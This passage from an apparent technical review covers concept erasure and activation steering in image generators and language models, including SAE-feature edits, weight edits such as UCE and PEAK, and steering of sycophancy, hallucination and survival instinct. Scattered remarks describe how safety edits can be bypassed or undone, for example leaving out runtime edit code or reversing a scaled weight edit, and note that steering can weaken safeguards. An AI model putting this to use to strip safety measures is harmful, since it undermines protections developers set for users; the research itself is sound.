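The method uses the features only to detect the target. At each denoising step, it marks the patches where the target's features are active, along with the patches next to them. It then replaces the activation of each marked patch with one from a random unmarked patch in the same image. To remove a horse from a field, for example, it fills the horse's patches with activations from the grass and sky. Every activation comes from the model itself, and there is no strength setting to tune.

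| Method | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Images with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 | 57.0 |
| SAeUron's features with patch replacement | 85.4 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 49.8 |
| SAEmnesia's features with patch replacement | 91.4 | 91.9 | 98.0 | 15.5 |

Patch replacement removed slightly fewer objects but preserved styles much better and produced far fewer faults. It still depends on detecting the target accurately. With SAeUron's features, replacing only the marked patches and not their neighbours reduced the removal score from 85.4% to 49.1%. For dogs, the fault rate fell only from 56.9% to 52.9%. If the target fills the whole image, there are no unmarked patches to copy, so the method uses random noise instead.

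The fault rates also make the nudity results harder to interpret. When SAEmnesia suppressed its top nudity feature, NudeNet made 47 detections, but 98% of the edited images had faults, so it may have missed body parts because the images were damaged. This damage didn't show up in the FID on ordinary captions, probably because nudity features are rarely active there. Patch replacement reduced SAEmnesia's detections to 27 and its fault rate to 39.7%, but slightly increased SAeUron's detections, from 18 to 21.

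Other studies have found that a clear feature isn't necessarily useful for steering. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that steering ordinary SAE features in another image generator, UnCLIP, tended to produce noisy images. *D-Scope* (2026) examined 150 SAEs in two families of diffusion transformers. Some reconstructed activations accurately but used few of their available features. Choosing features by comparing the target concept with others made steering towards the target more effective, but didn't consistently preserve the rest of the image. Developers therefore have to test the edit itself, because an SAE's reconstruction error and a feature's description don't reliably predict how well it will work.

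### One list of features for several blocks

A separate SAE for each block gives a developer several unrelated lists of features. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained one SAE with 10,240 features for four blocks of SDXL and all 50 denoising steps. Small adapters adjust each block's activations before they enter the SAE, and another component corrects for the denoising step. The SAE has 28.1 million parameters, compared with 104.9 million for four separate ones. It left 40.0% of the activations' variance unexplained, compared with 49.2% for the separate SAEs, which other researchers had trained on a one-step version of SDXL.

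The shared list made it possible to follow a concept across the four blocks. Activity related to a concept moved from the earliest block to the later ones as denoising proceeded, so an edit at one block may miss part of the concept. SharedSAE selects ten features at each block and subtracts a multiple of their contributions from the block's output. It doesn't replace the activation with a reconstruction, and it limits the size of the change at each step.

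For 139 I2P prompts whose unedited images NudeNet had flagged, it still flagged only one image after editing. In a separate comparison on 142 prompts, editing reduced the number of flagged images from 59 to one, while the best competing method left 16. Lei and Yao took the competitors' results from another paper, so differences in set-up could again explain part of the gap. As with SAEmnesia, faults in the edited images could also have lowered the count.

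When Lei and Yao repeated the selection with different random seeds, about seven of the ten features stayed the same on average. The rest may have changed because several features have similar effects, or because some of the ten have little to do with the concept.

### Features in the text encoder and the choice of layer

Editing features can also remove a concept before image generation begins. Concept Steerers (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) trains an SAE on the output of the text encoder and changes the target concept's features there. The encoder runs once per prompt, so one edit affects every denoising step. *SAEmnesia* notes that an attacker may still be able to trigger the concept in the image network, which the edit leaves unchanged.

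Text-to-video generators use text encoders too, and *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* compared how often a concept still appeared in the videos after the same kind of edit at different encoder layers. For each concept, the edit worked best at one layer and less well at earlier and later ones. The best layer differed between concepts. Editing at the wrong layer often suppressed a broad category but not the specific concept.

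The choice of which layer to edit matters because each layer represents the prompt differently. Suppose one layer represents a French horn and a trumpet in nearly the same way, while a later one separates them. An edit at the earlier layer must either affect both instruments or leave part of the horn behind, while an edit at the later layer can remove the horn with less effect on the trumpet.

The paper's method, CLEAR, searches for the best layer while it trains the SAE. It compares the features' activations on prompts with the concept and on related prompts without it. Features that are active on the related prompts count as shared, and the rest count as specific to the target. The search minimises

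log(1 + S_shared / S_specific),

where S is the total activation of each kind of feature. If the shared features total 8 and the specific ones 2, the value is log 5, or about 1.61. A layer where both total 5 has a value of only 0.69, so the search prefers it.

During generation, CLEAR reduces each feature in proportion to how specific it is to the target concept. If a feature responds to the related prompts three quarters as strongly as the most active feature, it gets a weight of 0.25, and an edit at strength 1 removes a quarter of its contribution. This protects features shared by several concepts, but only if the related prompts cover those concepts. Under the paper's formula, a feature that none of those prompts activates counts as fully specific to the target, even if it represents something unrelated.

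In the video generator Wan2.2-5B, CLEAR reduced the share of frames with a French horn from 70.4% to 7.8%, compared with 26.8% for the best earlier method. It also caused less visible damage. The choice of layer probably explains only part of the improvement, because the earlier methods also differed in how they removed the concept.

### When features improve on a plain direction

For removing a single known target, the evidence favours a plain direction over learned features. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, CASteer left far fewer nudity detections than SAeUron. When the target was Snoopy, CLIP still recognised him in 72.5% of SAeUron's images, about twice the share for CASteer. Better settings for SAeUron might narrow these gaps, but having to find them is a disadvantage.

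Using learned features also takes more data and computation. SharedSAE was trained on 10,000 prompts, while CASteer used 50 pairs for Snoopy. After training, the developer still has to run the generator on examples of each target to choose its features. An SAE also adds some computation during generation, although SAeUron needed only 2.8 GB of memory and 0.2 GB of storage.

Learned features are worth the extra effort when a developer wants to remove many concepts or inspect an edit before using it. A map of where a feature is active can show that an edit for dogs depends on paws, which a single averaged direction would not show. Features can also help researchers check other edits. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test whether a removed concept can return.

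Features may be most useful for deciding where to edit. They locate objects well, while plain steering often fails because it selects the wrong content to edit. Patch replacement already uses features to detect the target and another method to remove it. Similarly, features could determine where to apply a plain steering direction, at a strength low enough to keep activations within their normal range.

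## Writing the removal into the weights

If a developer publishes a generator's weights, anyone who downloads them can leave out the code for a runtime edit. A weight edit comes with the model and works in any software that could load the original. The removal isn't strictly permanent, since a user can retrain the model. But *Concept Acupuncturist* argues that undoing it requires changing the weights rather than just bypassing an add-on.

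### Which runtime edits fit into a matrix

A developer can fold an edit into a layer's weight matrix W if the edit is the same linear operation on every input. Removing a direction d at strength β always qualifies, and the new weights are

W′ = W − β d dᵀW.

At β = 1 this equals (I − ddᵀ)W. Permanently ablating an MLP neuron is even simpler, since the developer only has to set its column in the layer's second matrix to zero.

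A gated removal can't be written into a weight matrix. Suppose d = (1, 0) and the gate removes d only when the activation's dot product with d is positive. The activation (5, 0) becomes (0, 0), while (−5, 0) stays as it is. No matrix can do both, because reversing the sign of a matrix's input only reverses the sign of its output, so a matrix that maps (5, 0) to zero also maps (−5, 0) to zero.

Steering by a fixed vector is an addition, not a multiplication, so it can be written into the bias, a constant vector that many layers add to Wz. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found that training can produce a similar effect in models without biases by using channels whose activations hardly vary. If a channel is always close to 2, adding (0.1, 0, −0.1) to its column of weights adds about (0.2, 0, −0.2) to every output.

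### GPT-6 Astra's edit to a small language model

A widely discussed weight edit from November 2026 turned out to be steering of this kind. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, better at mathematics without training it. Qwen often repeats the same reasoning until it runs out of space. Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

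Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the procedure from Astra's logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version that loops. Astra took the difference between the two groups' average activations as its loop direction u. It then edited columns of the second MLP matrix in layers 15 and 19:

wⱼ′ = wⱼ − α (u · wⱼ) u.

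Editing every column at α = 1, which is plain ablation, raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 33%, and α = 3 raised it to 48%. A random direction gave only 12.5%. The final version reached 55% by editing 64 columns in each layer at α = 6, so a column whose component along u had been 1 ended up with −5. Astra tested each setting on a fresh batch of problems, so small differences between settings are unreliable.

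Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that this is a special case of context-dependent steering. If h is the list of neuron activations, the edit adds (v · h)u to the layer's output, where v holds one number per edited column. The direction u is fixed, and the strength v · h depends linearly on the current activations. The choice of columns therefore partly gates the edit, because it is strong only where those neurons are active. The gating is imperfect, though. Syed found that the 64 neurons in each layer wrote only 40–56% more along u on looping text than on finished answers, so the edit also acts when the model isn't looping.

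Wang and colleagues conclude that Astra behaved like a clever researcher applying known methods, and other results support this. Astra found u in 15 minutes but needed about eight hours to choose the columns and strengths. Barry replaced that search with a standard optimisation that takes about a minute per run. Barry's edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test. The source of u mattered less in Barry's tests, where a direction from the small model's own output scored 47.8%, although Wang and colleagues had found Astra's short written texts substantially more effective.

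A successful edit also doesn't show where a fault comes from. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave the same task to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the score from 6.7% to as much as 58.1% by changing only the output end of the model. Syed reached 45.7% by training 1,398 weights, nearly two thirds of them in the most constant channels of the first three layers. Likewise, an edit that stops a concept from appearing may leave the part of the network that produces it unchanged.

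Developers can also choose v deliberately. *Steer2Edit* turns a steering vector into a separate small edit for each attention head or neuron, ΔW = λukᵀ, where k is an input direction that triggers the edit only on relevant inputs. *Steering language models with weight arithmetic* instead fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show the opposite, then subtracts one copy's weight change from the other's. This gives a direction in the weights without starting from activations, and it often generalises further than activation steering.

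### ESD, UCE, MACE and RECE

The best-known weight edits for image generators are ESD (2023) and UCE, MACE and RECE (all 2024). Researchers now use them mainly as baselines.

ESD fine-tunes the model to move away from the target concept. Where a diffusion model normally exaggerates the difference a prompt makes to its noise prediction, ESD trains the edited model ε to reverse that difference when it receives the target prompt c:

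ε(x, c) ≈ ε₀(x) − η [ε₀(x, c) − ε₀(x)].

Here x is the unfinished image, ε₀ is a frozen copy of the original model, ε₀(x) is its prediction without a prompt, and η sets the strength. If the original predicts 2 at some point without a prompt and 5 with "Van Gogh", then at η = 1 the edited model learns to predict −1. The frozen copy supplies all the training targets, so the developer needs no pictures. One version, ESD-x, changes the cross-attention layers, and another, ESD-u, changes the rest. Kim and Qi describe a milder alternative, common to many fine-tuning methods, that trains the model to treat the target as a broader concept, for example "Van Gogh" as "artist". ESD's formula has no term for preserving other concepts, so their protection depends on how far the effects of training spread.

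UCE does include them. It edits the matrices that produce the keys and values in cross-attention, and chooses the new matrix W to minimise

Σ ‖W eᵢ − W₀ tᵢ‖² + Σ ‖W rⱼ − W₀ rⱼ‖².

W₀ is the original matrix, eᵢ is the text vector of a concept to erase, tᵢ is the vector of its replacement, and rⱼ is the vector of a retained concept. The first sum sends the erased concepts elsewhere and the second holds the retained ones still. The solution needs no training:

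W = W₀ (Σ tᵢeᵢᵀ + Σ rⱼrⱼᵀ) (Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ + Σ rⱼrⱼᵀ)⁻¹.

Editing the weights can also change concepts that the developer listed neither for removal nor for preservation. For example, let W₀ leave vectors unchanged, and suppose the developer wants to map e = (1, 0) to t = (0, 1) while keeping r = (0.8, 0.6) fixed. The formula gives a matrix with rows (0, 1.33) and (1, −0.33), which does both exactly. But it also moves an unlisted concept, (−0.6, 0.8), to (1.07, −0.87), a shift of 2.36, compared with 1.41 for the target itself. Real text vectors have hundreds of components, which leaves more room to avoid such side effects, and closed-form methods usually add terms that discourage unnecessary changes. Still, this problem may be part of the reason UCE altered ordinary images more than any other method in Wu and colleagues' nudity comparison.

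MACE, which was designed to remove many concepts, combines a change to the attention layers with LoRA, a small trainable addition to a weight matrix. RECE starts from a closed-form edit like UCE's, finds text vectors that still produce the concept, erases those too, and repeats the process.

### Choosing which units to change

Unlike these four methods, ConceptPrune looks for the units that represent the concept. It finds neurons in the image network's MLP layers that are associated with the target and sets them to zero, much as Bau and colleagues did with GAN channels. Two methods from 2026 use the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. They can't simply fold a feature edit into a matrix, because an autoencoder sets most features to zero and so acts as a nonlinear gate. But a whole block of a network is also nonlinear, and fine-tuning can train it to imitate the gated edit.

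*Concept Acupuncturist*, from October 2026, changes the weights of a single cross-attention block. It uses four publicly available autoencoders for different blocks of SDXL-Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only one to four denoising steps. Using 50 prompts per concept, it scores the features much as SAeUron does, picks the block with the highest-scoring feature, and keeps the features that score at least a fifth as high. It multiplies the top feature by a negative number, between −5 and −9 depending on the concept, and the others by proportionally less. The decoder then computes corrected outputs for the block from the edited features. The developer stores them with the block's inputs, adds unchanged pairs from prompts without the concept, and trains the block on both. Since the inputs are already stored, the rest of the generator doesn't need to run during training, which cuts the time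 from about 21 minutes to 11.

The table gives averages over four targets: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. "Removed" is the percentage of images in which a classifier did not find the target. The FID seems to measure distance from the unedited model's images, since it is close to zero for an edit that changed almost nothing.

| Method | SDXL-Turbo, one step: removed | FID | SDXL: removed | FID | Stable Diffusion 1.4: removed | FID |
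|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | – | – | – | – | – |
| ESD | 17.2 | 0.6 | 41.6 | 81.0 | 73.3 | 87.0 |
| UCE | 41.5 | 21.2 | 45.0 | 96.7 | 66.2 | 65.1 |
| ConceptPrune | 38.8 | 27.3 | 77.9 | 197.3 | 51.3 | 81.1 |
| SAeUron | 43.7 | 27.9 | 42.1 | 47.4 | 97.4 | 266.8 |
| *Concept Acupuncturist* | 80.0 | 29.8 | 89.2 | 43.4 | 95.4 | 82.3 |

The new method leads most clearly on SDXL, where it removed the most and changed other images the least. ConceptPrune removed nudity from every SDXL image, but its FID was 259, so many of those images were probably ruined. The same goes for SAeUron on Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD had no effect on one-step generation with SDXL-Turbo, perhaps because it relies on intervening over many steps. The classifier is also sometimes unreliable. It did not find Van Gogh's style in 57.7% of the unedited SDXL-Turbo images, and those count as successes.

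On SDXL-Turbo, the method removed only 45.6% of parachutes. When the target was nudity, it sometimes removed the whole person. It suppresses a concept without replacing it, whereas a method such as UCE can redirect "naked" to "clothed".

PEAK, from August 2026, trains the model on the features directly. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PEAK*, trained an autoencoder with 1,280 features on one cross-attention block of Stable Diffusion 1.4. To find the features for nudity, they ran 100 pairs of matched prompts and multiplied each feature's average activation by the share of denoising steps in which it was among the most active. They kept features that scored high with the concept and low without it. Fine-tuning then minimises

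mean of zᵢ² over target features + λ · mean of (zⱼ − zⱼ⁰)² over all others,

where z is a feature's activation in the edited model and z⁰ its activation in the original. The first term pushes the target features to zero, not to negative values, and the second holds the rest in place. Training changes the cross-attention weights and takes only 100 steps, after which the developer can discard the autoencoder.

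On the I2P prompts, the number of exposed body parts fell from 582 to 6. The FID comes from 1,000 ordinary captions. STEREO, included for comparison, is a 2025 method built to withstand deliberate attacks.

| Method | Body parts detected | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 582 | – |
| UCE | 138 | 46.2 |
| MACE | 97 | 54.1 |
| ESD | 70 | 47.5 |
| RECE | 54 | 42.2 |
| STEREO | 6 | 54.2 |
| PEAK | 6 | 41.6 |

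Both the choice of features and the second term matter. When Jiang and colleagues trained against randomly chosen features, the count was 619, slightly higher than with no edit. Without the second term, the count was zero, but the FID rose to 184.9. The features are also less specific than the paper suggests. Zeroing three features for breasts reduced detections of breasts from 283 to 7, but it also reduced detections of armpits from 115 to 38 and of bellies from 132 to 52. This is harmless when all three are unwanted, but it would be a problem for a developer who wanted to allow swimwear.

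Training uses only prompts for the target, so the second term preserves other features in those images but does not cover images of anything else. The low FID suggests that this protection was enough for ordinary captions.

PEAK gained little over the simpler UCE on Snoopy, an easier target. After PEAK removed Snoopy, CLIP recognised him in none of the images and still recognised 94.8% of other concepts. With UCE, which uses one formula and no autoencoder, the figures were 0.4% and 95.1%. PEAK did better on Van Gogh. Both methods removed about the same amount of his style, but PEAK kept 81.6% of other styles, while UCE kept 73.3%.

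### Undoing, combining and paying for edits

A service with different rules for adults and children could apply a runtime edit only to children's requests, but with a weight edit it would have to keep two copies of the changed layers. Whether someone can undo a weight edit without the original weights depends on the edit's strength. Plain ablation removes the part of W along d, which can't be recovered from the new weights. Astra's edit only multiplied that part by −5, so anyone who knows u and the edited columns can divide that part by −5 and recover the original, apart from rounding. This hardly matters when the original weights are public, as with Stable Diffusion, because users can download them.

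Editing the weights costs more at the start but adds nothing to the cost of each image afterwards. *Concept Acupuncturist* reports that three runtime methods increased SDXL-Turbo's generation time by 14.4% (SAFREE), 73.3% (SAeUron) and 125.8% (TraSCE). At $4 an hour for a graphics processor, the extra time costs between $110 and $960 per million images. Eleven minutes of fine-tuning costs about 75 cents at the same rate, and SAeUron's extra time would cost more than that after about 1,300 images. These figures leave out training the autoencoders and searching for good settings, and a plain steering direction should need much less computation than SAeUron.

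Edits that change only a few weights can still interfere with each other. Suppose a developer first removes a = (1, 0, 0) from a layer's output and then b = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The first edit leaves the activation (0, 5, 1) unchanged because it has no component along a. The second changes it to (−2.4, 1.8, 1), which reintroduces a component of −2.4 along a. The developer can avoid this by removing everything in the plane of a and b at once, which gives (0, 0, 1), but this also removes more of any other information the layer represents in that plane.

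Edits can interfere with each other even when they change mostly different weights. Syed combined Astra's edit with a second edit that changed 139,750 weights through training, only 58 of which Astra's edit had also changed. The model scored 52.1% on MATH-500 with Astra's edit alone, 45.6% with the trained edit alone, and 49.7% with both, because the combination made it stop reasoning too early. With the trained edit at half strength, the combination reached 62.2%. Developers who combine edits may therefore need to adjust strengths that worked separately.

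The same problem appeared with images. Nudity and Van Gogh's style depended mainly on different blocks of SDXL-Turbo, so *Concept Acupuncturist* could copy both edited blocks into one model. Both removals remained as complete as before, but the FID rose from 89.8 to 106.1 in the test for nudity and from 77.3 to 86.2 in the test for Van Gogh. Churches and parachutes depended on the same block, which therefore had to be fine-tuned for one and then the other. The second round reduced the removal of churches from 80% to 64%, and the FID rose from about 50 to 67. A service that adds a target every month would make many more than two edits. It would be safer to keep the original weights and recompute all the removals from them whenever the list of targets changes. This takes little compute with UCE, because each new target adds only one term to the sum.

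## Steering the behaviour of a text generator

Developers mostly steer language models to change behaviours such as how readily they flatter the user or make things up. The standard method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), dates from 2024 and starts much as CASteer does, by comparing activations with and without the target. But each token a language model generates becomes part of the input for the next, so a small change to the activations early in a reply can change everything that follows.

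### Contrastive activation addition

The developer first collects questions that each come with two opposed answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. For sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, a question might state a political opinion and ask whether the model agrees. The model reads each question with both answers, and the developer records the residual stream at the answer, after a chosen layer. The direction v is again the difference between the two average activations, which equals the average of the differences on the individual questions. While the model writes its reply, the developer changes the residual stream x at each token to

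x′ = x + αv.

A positive strength α encourages the behaviour and a negative one discourages it. CAA has no gate, so it applies the same change to every token, whatever the text is about. These tools can weaken a model's safeguards as well as strengthen them.

The average does not show how much the differences vary from question to question. Differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), which is close to both, but differences of (3, 0) and (−2, 3) average to (0.5, 1.5), which is close to neither. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works better when the individual differences point the same way and when the two groups of activations are well separated. A developer can check both conditions before steering.

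Steering also requires choosing a layer. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose layers for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and survival instinct, in four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Each steering direction came from between 204 and 900 questions. Raj steered every layer at strengths of 1 and −1, found the layer where the effects of the two strengths differed most, and then tried nine strengths from −2 to 2 on the nine layers around it. The best layers were roughly a third to half of the way through the two Llama models and Mistral, but about two thirds through Qwen2.5. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, saw a similar pattern when they steered with the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Steering early layers tended to make the output chaotic, and steering late layers had little effect.

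A strength of 1 means little by itself, because the size of the push also depends on the length of v. Raj therefore rescaled the directions at each layer to the same length and reported the relative strength,

η = |α| · ‖v‖ / r,

where r is the average length of the residual stream at that layer. If v has length 4 and the residual stream has length 30, then α = 1.5 gives η = 0.2, so the push is a fifth as long as the activation it changes.

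### How far a model can be steered

Weak steering may have no visible effect, and strong steering can leave the model unable to answer ordinary questions. Raj had the model choose between two answers and measured how much steering changed the probability it gave to the one showing the behaviour. Raj also measured how much accuracy the model lost on three standard tests: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (predicting how everyday situations continue).

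For each behaviour and each sign of α, Raj picked the strength with the largest gain among those that satisfied

L(ΔAₖ) ≥ −ε for every test k.

ΔAₖ is the change in accuracy on test k, L is the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, and ε is the permitted loss, set at 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. If no strength both helped and met the condition, the chosen strength was zero, which leaves the model unsteered. Raj then fixed the layer and strength and tested them on new questions. A setting passed if it still shifted the behaviour in the intended direction and kept within the permitted loss, and Raj did not retry settings that failed.

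Four models, seven behaviours and two signs make 56 cases.

| Permitted loss of accuracy | Cases with a nonzero strength | Passed on new questions | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

Across all the settings chosen, behaviour shifted about as much on new questions as on those used for choosing, with average gains of 12.4 and 12.5 points respectively. Keeping accuracy loss within the permitted limit was harder, especially when that limit was tightest: 23 of the 24 settings still shifted the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the limit.

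Some of those failures may be statistical noise, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering changes the outcome on 6% of 1,500 questions and corrects as many answers as it spoils. The model is no less accurate than before, but the confidence interval for the change in accuracy still extends more than 1 point below zero, so the setting fails. A developer who needs to keep losses below 1 point would have to test on many more questions.

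The usable range also differed between models, and no model was consistently the easiest to steer. If a loss of up to 1 point was allowed, four of Mistral's five settings passed and none of Llama 2's three did. If up to 3 points were allowed, Mistral had the lowest pass rate (8 of 14) and Qwen2.5 had the highest (12 of 14).

Staying within the limit on three tests didn't protect other abilities. At the settings chosen for a 3-point loss, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. But Raj used only 64 of its problems, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. The models also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, and this effect grew as the relative strength increased.

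A 12-point shift between two ready-made answers is modest, and it didn't always carry over to free writing. Raj gave the steered models 24 open-ended prompts per behaviour and had another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, score the replies from 0 to 4. Steering worked as intended for sycophancy, which scored 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. For hallucination, the unsteered score was 1.86, and steering in either direction raised it to about 2.08. Steering towards refusal lowered the refusal score slightly, from 2.62 to 2.51. Multiple-choice tests alone would not have shown these results. Raj excluded 12 of the 288 comparisons, all on Llama 3.1, because at least one reply was still unfinished at the 4,096-token limit.

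### The Golden Gate Bridge and the coffee feature

Steering with SAE features became widely known through a May 2024 demonstration. When Templeton and colleagues held Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal activation, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic then let the public talk for a day to Golden Gate Claude, a version of this model that mentioned the bridge in answers on almost any subject.

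Holding a feature at a fixed value is called clamping. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the steps: run the SAE, set the chosen feature's activation f to a value α, rebuild the activation, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct the first time. If d is the feature's direction, the result simplifies to

x′ = x + (α − f) d.

Clamping is therefore steering with a strength that depends on how active the feature already is. If α = 20, a token where the feature is at 5 gets a push of 15, and a token where it is inactive gets the full 20. This explains why the bridge came up in unrelated conversations. Setting α to zero ablates the feature.

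Ronge and colleagues repeated the main steps of the 2024 work on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. A language model had already labelled each feature based on the texts that activated it. They reproduced the basic results. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and was more active in sentences more closely related to coffee. When given a sentence about a favourite drink to continue, the model wrote about cocktails by default and about coffee when the feature was turned up. Turning the feature down removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast drink, but the replacement was an odd passage about a "100% natural" product for gaining muscle or losing weight.

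Another coffee feature, in layer 29, was labelled "references to coffee" but was also active on "coffin", because it responded to the letters "coff". Ronge and colleagues gave the model the start of a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral. Without steering, the model wrote about a coffin. When they strongly suppressed the feature, it wrote "casket" instead.

For concept erasure, this is a failure in two ways. An editor trying to remove coffee would also have changed funeral vocabulary. An editor trying to remove coffins would have removed the word but kept the idea, and counting uses of the word "coffin" would have made this look like a complete success. Other labels had similar faults. A feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences also responded to exposure in photography, and one labelled as Morocco responded to other words containing "mor".

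Ronge and colleagues leave open whether such features mix several concepts or merely have the wrong label. In the coffee case the label may well be wrong, since a model that wrote it from texts mostly about coffee would have had no reason to mention spelling. The layer may also matter. Layer 29 is close to the end of the network, where the model selects its next token, so features for pieces of words are less surprising there than in the middle. Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand and give no failure rate, but they argue that a few easily found faults are enough to worry anyone who wants to use features in a safety-critical system.

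The useful strength varied widely here too. Ronge and colleagues used a strength of 2 for a feature about coffee, 10 for one about regret and 15 for one about hypothetical statements. They also criticise an earlier Anthropic study, which found that strengths between −5 and 5 did little harm to a model's MMLU score, because a feature that has no effect at those strengths would also leave the score unchanged.

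### One direction, several effects

All of these methods treat a direction as a single concept and the strength as the amount of that concept. Under this idea, called the linear representation hypothesis, adding more of a direction should give more of the same concept, and adding two directions should give both concepts together. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found counterexamples to both predictions in commonly used language models.

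In the first experiment, Hewitt trained one vector to steer a model towards four tasks, each at a different strength. One task was to write replies with a negative tone. At each strength, the model performed the assigned task and not the other three. In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that steered the model towards different tasks when used separately, but towards an unrelated third task when added together.

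Later layers can produce such effects because they are not linear. Let r be the amount of an activation along some direction, and suppose three neurons in a later layer together compute

ReLU(r − 1) − 2 · ReLU(r − 2) + ReLU(r − 3).

A network's response to a push of strength r along one direction can be 1 at r = 2, but zero when r is 1 or less, or 3 or more. A behaviour that depends on this response appears at medium strength and disappears when the push gets stronger, while other neurons can respond to a different range. Pushing along two directions at once can also have an effect that neither push has alone. If a and b are the amounts along the two directions, a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) stays at zero when one amount is 1 and the other is 0, but becomes active when both are 1.

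If such cases are common, a developer can't label a direction by testing it at only one strength. A vector that makes a model politer at α = 1 might do something unrelated at α = 3, and two edits that are harmless alone might be harmful together. The angle between two directions would be of little help in predicting these effects, and Raj found that it only weakly predicted how steering one behaviour affected another.

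It is disputed how common it is for a steering vector's effect to change as its strength increases. Hewitt deliberately trained vectors to behave this way, using gradient descent, the step-by-step search used to train networks. Because a layer has thousands of units, the search may find vectors that no one would get by averaging activations. Hewitt anticipates this objection and replies that averages are no more natural than trained vectors, which steer better and preserve the quality of the text better. This reasonably answers the claim that averaging reveals the model's true concepts, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary CAA direction changes its effect as the strength increases. Raj's hallucination directions may be a mild example, since steering either way raised the score.

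Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested ordinary steering vectors more directly. If a vector encodes a concept, an SAE should break it down into features that include the one for that concept. Shukla tried this for 950 concepts, using four ways of making the vectors and five layers of the small model Gemma-2-2B-IT. The matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than chance. The problem could be the vectors or the features they were compared against. If many feature labels are as unreliable as "references to coffee", a vector that does encode its concept could fail this test.

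There is still good evidence that many directions are at least roughly linear over the range in which people use them. Hewitt accepts that adding vectors works well in practice and that simple linear classifiers can read many concepts from activations. Raj's controls also show that the content of a direction matters. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on the target behaviour, and nor did vectors built from the same questions with half of the answer pairs swapped at random. Random vectors adjusted to disturb unrelated text as much as CAA did were no more effective. These results support calling a vector "the direction that reduces sycophancy at this layer and strength", but they don't establish that it represents only sycophancy. Hewitt advises relying on thorough testing of each intervention.

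### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Telling a language model what to do is often more effective than steering it. AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, compared the two on Gemma 2 models by asking them to follow an ordinary instruction while working in a given concept, such as baseball. Another model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

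score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't score well by filling the reply with the target concept, such as baseball, while ignoring the question. Prompting ranked first and fine-tuning second, and SAE features were not competitive with either.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that this was partly unfair to SAEs, and their results partly support them. AxBench used existing labels written by a language model and the same strength for every feature. Jørgensen and Hansen made new labels from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active in most of the posts with that tag and in few others. They discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect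 the output, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a separate strength for each from 20 values between 100 and 575.

With these changes, the features scored close to LoRA, the fine-tuning method in AxBench, but still below prompting. Better labels and better strengths probably both contributed. Some of the improvement must also come from keeping only the 50 best matches, and the concept a developer needs may not be among them. The result suggests that the features were more useful than AxBench had implied and that finding the right one is the difficult part.

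Jørgensen and Hansen point out that comparing steering with prompting may seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. For most purposes, a developer should still use whichever method works best. But AxBench measures how well a method adds a concept, such as baseball, while content safety usually requires removing one, sometimes when the user is asking for it. A good AxBench score is therefore little evidence that a method can do this.

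Neurons can also supply steering vectors without any training, regardless of how many of them have a single function. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so a developer can add it directly to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons by what activated them and what they contributed. The output vectors of these neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did. In a companion article, they found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which could make the choice of layer matter less than it does for CAA.

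Pushing a single neuron hard enough can greatly change a model's output. The website *Neuron Persona Library* records what happened when its developers pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down and asked the model who it was. About 4% of the replies (34,220 of 884,736) described the model as someone or something other than an AI, including a smallpox virus when one neuron was pushed up.

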